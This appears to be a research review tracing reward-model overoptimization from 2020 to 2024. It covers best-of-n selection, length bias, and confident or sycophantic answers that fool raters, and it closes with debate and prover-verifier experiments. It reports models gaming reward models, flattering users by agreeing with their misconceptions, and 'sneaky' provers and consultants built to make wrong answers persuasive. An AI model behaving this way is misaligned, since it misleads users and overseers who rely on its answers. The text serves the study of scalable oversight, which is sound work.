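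In the 2020 tests, a larger reward model fixed only one of these two faults. The bias toward an added "What should I do?" disappeared, with the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scoring the unaltered summary higher 74.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The length bias hardly changed. On edits that shortened a summary, the two reward models favored the improvement 66.0% and 63.6% of the time, still about ten points below raters. Nor did the larger model do better on every conspicuous fault. When the researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice, the smaller model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time and the larger one only 58.4%. Lambert does report a benefit from size in the later curves, which turn over later and more gently when the reward model is larger.

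## 2020 to 2022: how raters judged the best of many samples

Reinforcement learning had pushed the model that wrote "thoghtwise" and "pls halp" 250 nats from its base model. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n, a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged. A developer draws n outputs for the same prompt from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 this is the base model, and a larger n means harder optimization. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change which output is kept. Each answer takes n times as much computing as a single output from the base model.

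### How far selection can move the output

Best-of-n can return an output only if it is among the n draws. If the base model writes it with probability p, the chance that at least one draw produces it is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

Selection therefore can't make any output more than n times as probable as it was under the base model, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. The limit on selection also applies to a whole class of outputs, such as all summaries that contain a particular non-word. Text that appears once in a million samples can appear at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64, even if the reward model scores it above everything else.

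The table shows the largest possible share of selected outputs with a given feature, based on how often the feature appears in the base model's outputs. The share reaches this maximum only if the reward model always scores outputs with the feature above outputs without it.

| How often the base model produces it | Best of 64 | Best of 2,048 | Best of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.2% | 6% |
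| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 19% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At n = 64, very strange text stays rare unless the base model already writes it fairly often. But a flaw found in one in a hundred ordinary outputs could appear in nearly half of the selected ones.

The KL divergence follows from a similar argument. Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that score lower than a given output. Best-of-n returns that output if it is drawn and the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which makes it n·u^(n−1) times as probable as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. For those outputs, log u averages −1/n, so

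KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives about 3.2 nats at n = 64 and 6.6 at n = 2,048. To move as far as Stiennon and colleagues' finished 1.3-billion-parameter model, at 18 nats, best-of-n would need about 180 million samples for every post. The derivation assumes that no two outputs have the same score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that the formula is in general an upper bound. For example, best-of-n moves less than the formula gives when a model keeps writing the same answer, because the reward model has little to choose from.

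### Summaries chosen from up to 2,048

Stiennon and colleagues drew Reddit summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model and selected the best of up to 2,048, using either ROUGE or one of three reward models. They then measured how often raters preferred the selected summaries. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely and so makes odd text even rarer.

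Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting them by any of the reward models, and its highest preference rate was substantially lower. With further optimization, its results also seemed to get worse much faster. On pairs of summaries from the same model at the same temperature, ROUGE agreed with a rater's choice 58% of the time, no better than a simple measure of how much each summary copied from the post. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed 66% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 71%, while two raters agreed 69% of the time.

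In 2017, Paulus and colleagues trained a summarizer on ROUGE, and it produced sentence fragments. Judging from the method, using ROUGE to select the best of many samples probably failed less conspicuously, because every candidate came from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries and had never trained on ROUGE. A summary can be in normal English and share many words with the reference but still be mediocre.

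One of the three reward models was an earlier version trained on about three quarters of the data. It was probably the reward model behind the 250-nat summaries, which was trained on the same amount of data. If so, its faulty scores led to "pls halp" under reinforcement learning but still gave better results than ROUGE under best-of-2,048. The final reward models had the additional advantage of training on about 11,900 comparisons involving summaries that earlier reward models had picked from 8 to 512 samples. The earlier version was trained on about 7,700 such comparisons, none with a summary picked from more than 63 samples.

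Stiennon and colleagues also report, without showing the data, that raters found best-of-n and PPO outputs similar in quality when their average reward was the same, although PPO had moved farther from the base model to reach that reward. This could suggest that quality depends on the reward reached, whichever method is used, and that best-of-n would eventually produce summaries as bad as PPO's.

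The comparisons they collected may indicate how far the finding extends. Raters compared best-of-8 summaries with those of a PPO model at 3.8 nats, best-of-64 with PPO at 9.4, and best-of-512 with PPO at 19.0. The selected summaries were at 1.2, 3.2 and 5.2 nats by the formula. If the researchers chose these pairs to match on reward, the similarity holds up to about 19 nats of PPO, far below 250.

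At higher reward scores, there may be no best-of-n output to compare with PPO's. If the scores of the base model's outputs followed a normal distribution, the best of 64 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 2,048 about 3.4. Raising that average to 5 would take about two million samples. PPO can keep raising the score by producing text that the base model would never write, and the worst summaries were of this kind.

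### Web answers chosen from 64

The next large test used longer answers and more careful checking. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and quote passages, and it then wrote a paragraph or so citing those passages. The researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 examples of people doing the same task, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers.

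Most raters had a university degree, and they spent about ten minutes on an average comparison. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each reference was, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose the more useful answer overall. Most of these steps were optional in 90% of comparisons.

Raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest imitation model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a version trained with reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model to the imitation model's answers 58% of the time. That version's KL divergence from the imitation model was about 12 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64 by the formula. Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement-learning model gave little benefit over best-of-n alone.

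Nakano and colleagues suggest overoptimization as one possible explanation. Most of the answers the reward model learned from came from imitation models or best-of-n selection, so its scores may have been more reliable for selected answers than for the new kinds of answer that reinforcement learning produced. They also suggest that reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied, which would leave less to gain from choosing among them.

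The paper's other explanations don't involve the reward model's faults. Best-of-64 uses far more computing per question. It also lets the model visit many more websites and lets the reward model score the results in hindsight, which helps when search results are unpredictable. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, unlike selection. So the ten-point difference doesn't establish that the reinforcement-learning answers were overoptimized, let alone that they looked strange.

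The 68% may somewhat overstate how much selection would help against other competitors, because both answers came from one model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, and found that votes between versions of one model were more lopsided than the versions' overall scores implied. The same may be true of two answers from a single model. The best-of-64 answers also beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

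To find out whether selection was exploiting the reward model's mistakes, the researchers trained a second reward model on separate comparisons. The first picked the winner and the second scored it. A mistake peculiar to the first would raise its own score but not the second's. They also had a way to avoid drawing n new answers for every estimate. After sorting N answers by the first model's score, the i-th from the bottom is the best of a random group of n with probability

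C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the second model's scores by these probabilities gives the expected result for any n up to N.

The second model's predictions matched raters' preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the predictions to be too optimistic at much larger n, because the second model shares some of the first model's faults. They considered the second model less reliable for answers from reinforcement learning, even at the level of optimization they used.

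### Larger n, without raters

Gao and colleagues went far beyond 64 in 2022, but with their "gold" reward model in place of raters. For best-of-n, the gold score fitted

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. They proposed this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If it peaked at n = 64, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about 900,000 samples.

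A small KL divergence doesn't make best-of-n safe. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to reward. They warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

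Here too, the curves don't show how the outputs looked to people, because the gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. A lower score could mean garbled text or a fluent answer that was less helpful. Either is possible when selecting the best of 60,000 samples, since something the base model writes once in 10,000 samples could then appear in almost every selected answer. The gold model was also trained on raters' choices, so it may have given high scores to wrong answers that raters found convincing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out cases where raters pick an answer that only appears to be what they want.

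No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people rate outputs chosen from thousands of samples. In 2024, researchers used best-of-n to make debaters more persuasive to human judges, but with far fewer samples. Recent work on large n is mostly theoretical. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons that the selected output wins. They assume that the reward model usually ranks pairs of ordinary outputs correctly. When n is too large, best-of-n can still select outputs that the reward model overrates, so they propose a variant that penalizes outputs the base model was unlikely to generate.

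That variant should help against rare, strange text, but it is less clear that it would help against errors that raters share. If the true ranking comes from raters, as Sriraman and Block say it often does in practice, a wrong answer that raters prefer counts as a win.

### Errors among ordinary answers

Choosing the best of n ordinary samples rarely yields bizarre text, at least at practical values of n, but it can yield convincing errors, because the base model makes plenty of mistakes in good prose. Suppose that one answer in 20 contains a plausible mistake that the reward model happens to overrate. A batch of 64 will include at least one such answer 96% of the time. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) gives the general argument that each score is the answer's quality plus a scoring error, so a larger batch is more likely to include an answer with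 a large error in its favor. A better evaluator reduces this risk, though not for mistakes that raters share.

WebGPT shows how such a mistake could get past raters who were checking carefully. Nakano and colleagues told raters to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without doing their own research. This made the task manageable, but a sourced claim can still be wrong. The researchers warn that this standard also rewards a model for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They didn't directly measure how often the model made things up, because raters had trouble spotting subtle cases. The false statements they did notice were usually errors in paraphrasing or combining sources. The citations also made the answers look more authoritative.

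In one failure they chose to illustrate the problem, the best-of-64 model was asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success. Relying on an untrustworthy website, it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Most readers would doubt this claim, but the sentence reads normally, and the same mistake on an unfamiliar subject would be much harder to notice.

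In another test, the researchers sampled 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" without selecting among them. Twenty mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on a specific culture elsewhere. Eight acknowledged that there is no standard wedding, but two of them said only that there is no standard *American* wedding. One of these two had the highest reward, so best-of-64 would have returned it. Its assumption that the question was about American weddings was common among the samples, and a rater comparing it with another answer about American weddings would have had little reason to object.

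Selection may also remove errors. The instructions listed unsupported claims first among the things raters should weigh, and the reward model could have learned to penalize them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of the largest model's best-of-64 answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3's. But Nakano and colleagues compared these answers with GPT-3's and not with single answers from the same web-browsing model, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from selection and how much from web access.

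## 2022 to 2024: length, confidence and agreement as grounds for approval

WebGPT's citations made its answers look authoritative even when the sources were poor. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several research groups measured how much similar features increase raters' approval. They studied confident wording, ChatGPT's tidy style, agreement with the user, and length, none of which makes an output bizarre.

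Most of the experiments did not optimize outputs against a reward; only the work on length and part of the work on agreement did. In the rest, researchers told a model to write in a certain style, or took answers from a finished product, and asked people to judge the outputs. Such experiments can show that raters have a weakness, but not whether training exploits it.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) changed the tone of answers with instructions that raters couldn't see. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some of the hidden instructions were to sound authoritative or uncertain, and others were to use simple or complex language. Raters from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, marked whether each of 1,500 answers contained various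 kinds of error. The researchers told the raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and then carefully checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
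| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When answers were written with no instruction about tone, raters reported about one factual error for every five that the researchers found. They reported one for every eleven when the wording was authoritative, and more than one for every two when it was cautious. Raters thought the authoritative answers were more accurate than the cautious ones, but the researchers found they were less accurate.

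The researchers' percentages are uncertain. If they divided their 300 answers evenly among the five styles, each percentage is based on about 60 answers, and the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% represents only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But even if the authoritative and cautious answers were equally accurate, the raters were mistaken, because they reported three times as many errors in the cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues also had another group of raters score how assertive each answer sounded. Raters reported fewer errors in the answers that sounded more assertive, regardless of the hidden instruction.

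Raters probably looked up very little. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically made more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking a pair for seven kinds of error.

Raters' general impressions of an answer also affected their marks. In an earlier experiment, the researchers paired some questions with answers to other questions. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though relevance doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

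In that experiment, separate raters scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may not have cared much about accuracy, or they may just as well not have noticed the errors. Other paid raters had marked the errors, and they may well have missed most of them too.

The outputs in these experiments were written in a certain style, not optimized to win approval. The one hint about optimization is that Llama 2 13B Chat, an RLHF-trained model, sounded more assertive than the other models at a given quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, because the models also differed in other ways.

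### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained smaller open models, of up to 13 billion parameters, to imitate ChatGPT's answers in conversations that people had posted online. This training used no reward, although RLHF had helped shape the style the models copied. About 70 Mechanical Turk workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which answer was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

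The imitation training did not improve factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. But the proportion of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as for ChatGPT. In one example, the researchers asked how a reinforcement-learning method called actor-critic improves on a simpler one called REINFORCE. Like ChatGPT, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The researchers judged its answer completely inaccurate, but a reader who didn't know the subject would have little reason to suspect it.

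The raters judged answers to different questions from those on the test, so these figures don't show how many of the approved answers were false. The drop from 20% to 15% may also have come partly from training the model on chatty answers and testing it on short ones, as Gudibande and colleagues suggest. Still, the ratings suggested that the model was nearly as good as ChatGPT, though it got half as many factual questions right.

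Programmers who judged ChatGPT's own answers also missed errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and labeled its answers sentence by sentence. They found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordier than the human ones. In a separate test, 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with the forum's. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked misinformation in them 39% of the time. Asked why they had preferred wrong answers, they said the answers were comprehensive and well expressed.

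These raters had relevant skills, and overall they rated the human answers higher for correctness and quality, so good presentation swayed only some of their judgments. But there were only twelve raters, and the 39% can't be attributed to RLHF. Kabir and colleagues didn't test a version of ChatGPT without it, and programmers might have missed just as many errors in an unoptimized model's answers.

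### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied sycophancy, which they define as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. One example involves a short argument that the sun looks white from space. Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 replied that the argument rested on "a flawed premise" when the user said they disliked it, but called it "a strong scientific argument" when the user said they liked it. A rater who saw only one of these replies and didn't know the physics would have trouble telling that the user's opinion had determined the verdict.

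To find out whether raters encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others were equal. No feature moved an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though a confident, authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Raters also favored truthful answers, but GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so if GPT-4 missed an error, the analysis would have counted the answer as true.

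The next experiment used 266 common misconceptions. A user states one, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and asks for a comment. Five raters without internet access judged each pair of answers, one that corrected the user with an explanation and a sycophantic one that argued for the misconception. The false belief was the user's, so the raters had no opinion of their own to defend. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

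The researchers instructed a model to write the misleading answers in this experiment, then drew 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Without the instruction, the model might have written such answers too rarely for selection to find them. The human results therefore suggest how well a model skilled at sycophancy could mislead people, not how often ordinary RLHF training produces such a model.

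The reward model used to train Claude 2 was easier to mislead in some comparisons. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, which may partly reflect a preference for detail, since a bare correction explains nothing. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The researchers also used the reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers from the model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about three quarters of the batches contained a truthful answer, but the reward model selected one in only about a quarter of the batches. Human raters may not be the source of all these errors, because the reward model's training data also included AI judgments.

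Sharma and colleagues also optimized ordinary outputs against this reward model, a test that bears more directly on reward exploitation. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising work because the user liked it, changing an answer to match the user's guess, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers reduced answer changes and repeated mistakes. Reinforcement learning increased biased praise and repeated mistakes. In another model, trained against a different reward model, it increased biased praise and answer changes, with no clear trend in repeated mistakes. These measurements were automatic, so it is unknown how raters would have judged the outputs.

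Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected, but every version with further training did. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so raters' comparisons are probably not the only cause.

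This newer work adds more evidence about models than about raters. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and concluded that current research doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. Sycophancy has persisted. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

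A reward model learns the biases that raters share, and optimization can then turn a slight preference into a habit. Suppose that raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, which is about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. An accurate reward model will score the confident answer higher by

log(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24

Under the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, this multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(0.24/β), or about 120 when β is 0.05. If 10% of the base model's answers were confident, about 93% would be confident after training. Even a 52% preference would raise the proportion to about 35%. These figures describe a theoretical optimum that real training may not reach. In this example, raters' slight preference for confidence makes the model confident nearly all the time, even though the reward model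 represents their preferences accurately.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this process for length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences: the WebGPT raters' choices between answers, votes on technical answers from the Stack Exchange forums, and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies. Language models simulating human raters then compared outputs from before and after this reinforcement learning.

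| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

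To isolate the effect of length, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared their rewards before and after training. On WebGPT, rewards within each group barely rose. Nearly all of the gain came from longer answers, and only about 2% was unrelated to length. That figure is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, 15% of the gain was unrelated to length, but the total gain was only a quarter as large.

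For the last row, the researchers discarded the reward model and used the formula

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. This reward contains no information about whether an answer is correct or even relevant, yet the resulting models won about as often as those trained on a learned reward. But the judges were simulated, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may favor length themselves. The experiment doesn't establish that people would have been equally satisfied.

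Raters in the WebGPT data chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model trained on their choices depended heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The reward model did not necessarily exaggerate how much raters cared about length. If it learned little else that predicted their choices, even a weak preference for length would largely determine how it ranked answers, though the scores would differ only slightly. Optimization would still favor the longer answers.

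Individual comparisons support this explanation. The reward models were unsure about most pairs. Their confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing also discarded some of the data, which may account for part of the fall.

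Balancing the training data by length worked better on Stack Exchange, where the reward model still predicted 61.9% of choices. The language model trained against it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and simulated raters preferred them to the standard model's answers 57% of the time. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had also found a length bias in their reward models that clearly exceeded the raters' own preference for length.

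### When the preference is right

Raters aren't necessarily wrong to like these features. A longer answer can include a step or a warning that a shorter one leaves out, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked longer answers only until repetition became a problem. Singhal and colleagues' results also suggest that training for length did more than add words. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave a win rate of 48%. The model trained only on length won 56% of the time, even though its answers were shorter than those. When trained without the KL penalty, it won 53% of the time. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so led the model to write more descriptive answers.

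Confidence can also be useful. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound uncertain, the models refused to answer 24% of the time, up from 3.5%. Someone who asks how to make sloe gin is right to prefer a recipe to a refusal. Among the remaining answers, however, the cautious ones had the lowest rate of factual errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Confidence was therefore a reasonable sign of helpfulness but a poor sign of accuracy. Complex language may have been a better sign of accuracy, since the researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones. This is weak evidence, because there were only about 60 answers of each kind.

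Agreement with the user is more clearly a problem when the user is wrong, because an honest answer would also agree with a user who is right. A rater who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell honest agreement from flattery.

A rule of thumb that works well on a base model's outputs can also stop working after training. If a model's longer answers tend to be more thorough, a rater in a hurry can reasonably choose the longer one. But if training on those choices makes every answer longer, even when the extra length adds nothing, length no longer indicates thoroughness, and the rater may be misled by continuing to rely on it.

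Asking raters to check for errors before giving an overall score may help. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, one group gave only an overall score, while another checked for specific errors first. The second group's overall scores corresponded more closely to the reported errors for almost every kind of error. Some of this is expected, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. A checklist can lower the score of a confident wrong answer only if the rater notices that it is wrong.

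## 2024: arguments and solutions selected to persuade a human judge

Several research groups have given raters more help than a checklist, such as a second model's counterarguments, solutions from a model trained to make them easy to check, or a list of possible flaws. To test whether this help works, they deliberately produced wrong answers that were hard to reject.

### One adviser or two opponents

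In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked raters questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The raters had to rely on language models that had the full text, typically about 7,000 tokens. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and each had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The researchers kept only questions that all earlier readers answered correctly with unlimited time but fewer than half answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story.

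In the consultancy format, a single model argued for an answer, and half the time the researchers assigned it the wrong one. In the debate format, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds and could attack each other's claims. A consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so raters read about the same amount in both formats. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked every quote that matched the text exactly.

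For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that a second copy of the model rated most likely to persuade a judge. That copy could not see the story either, and its rating, which served as the proxy reward, contained no information about which answer was right. By the usual formula, best-of-16 selection shifts the arguments only about 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the model's unselected output, so the optimization was light.

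In the main test, 21 raters made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right in 78% of consultancies and 88% of debates. On a separate set of questions, raters who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time. People who could read the stories had scored 89% on the dataset's hard questions, though Khan and colleagues expected them to do better on this filtered set.

The average for consultancy gives equal weight to consultants with the right answer and consultants with the wrong one, so it doesn't show how often raters accepted wrong answers. Raters did worse with consultants who were wrong. The false positive rate must have been between 22%, the rate if raters had done equally well with both groups, and 44%, the rate if they had believed every consultant who was right. In debates, raters chose the wrong answer 12% of the time.

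Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 mistakes. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the rater failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, which quoted passages that favored its answer and avoided those that refuted it. A convincing argument for a wrong answer could therefore consist largely of accurate quotes. Raters often asked about contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was leaving it out. Only 14% of the mistakes involved a rater who agreed with a consultant that had offered no plausible evidence.

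An opponent can supply the missing quotes only if it finds them. In 67% of the debates that raters judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen its evidence badly, and in 25% the rater had misread the debate or overlooked something important. (A mistake could have more than one cause.) Raters could also tell fairly well when they might be wrong. Discarding debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%.

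The design came from an earlier project with human advocates. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited participants mostly from New York University's debate team for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their raters were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Raters decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so a rater already at 80% had to reach about 83% for another round to raise their score. In a third of the debates that raters judged wrongly, the rater had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the rater's final reasoning.

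When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two formats. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at deceiving or arguing, or that their prompts didn't bring out its abilities. Prompts may well have mattered, because Khan and colleagues found an advantage for debate in every test with GPT-4 models, including one with no selection of arguments.

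### What happened as the arguments became more persuasive

Most of the evidence on this question comes from model judges. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the winners. As the debaters became more persuasive, GPT-4-Turbo judged debates more accurately, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, its accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, and selection helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues explain that RLHF-trained models already argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers have more room to improve.

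The evidence from human judges points in the same direction, but there is much less of it. In another experiment, raters judged arguments from two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with the best of 4 arguments and GPT-3.5 with the best of 16. As consultants, these models were much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and raters' accuracy differed less between consultants arguing for the right answer and those arguing for a wrong one. In debates, raters were less accurate than with GPT-4 models. When Michael and colleagues compared human advocates with GPT-4, they likewise found that the more skilled advocates raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies.

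But those comparisons are between different advocates, so they don't isolate the effect of optimization. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 models throughout and compared no selection with choosing the best of up to 16 arguments, people's accuracy in debates without live questioning stayed between 86% and 92%. The questions and prompts also changed from test to test, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. It is reasonably clear that a stronger model misleads people more as a lone adviser, but unclear whether choosing among 16 arguments adds much.

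A model judge's preferences are also an imperfect guide to people's. In the model-judged tournament, the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 was more than twice as large as the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. With human raters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 gave very similar results.

Debate's advantage probably depends on the verified quotes. In a survey, 81% of the raters who replied said they relied mostly on quotes, and model judges became less accurate when debaters couldn't use them. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. The hidden text also mattered. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten ordinary benchmarks, where the debaters had no private information, debate did worse than simpler methods on nine.

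### Math solutions to check in 45 seconds

In a math problem, raters have all the information they need, and the difficulty is following the reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school problems and tested how well people could check its work.

The method uses a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which was typically pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The sneaky prover's successful solutions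 are added to the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

In the main human test, 75 raters had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers told them to be lenient about language and focus on the mathematics. Each rater saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions, and raters never learned whether their verdicts were right. Together they gave almost 16,000 verdicts.

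For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Raters became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the prover couldn't solve reliably. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), raters made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

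These solutions were bizarre and mostly correct, a combination that raters who only compare summaries or chat answers would probably never reward. The reward depended only on the final answer, which the researchers could check exactly, so the prover was not exploiting a mistaken reward model. As a result, odd prose no longer indicated a wrong solution, and a rater who couldn't follow the steps had little else to judge by.

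The helpful prover kept its solutions readable. By the end of training, raters checked them as accurately as the starting model's, but the prover had gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". They suggest that a second model could make finished solutions readable, so that the first need only be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* later developed this idea with a "translator" that rewrites a fixed solver's solutions.

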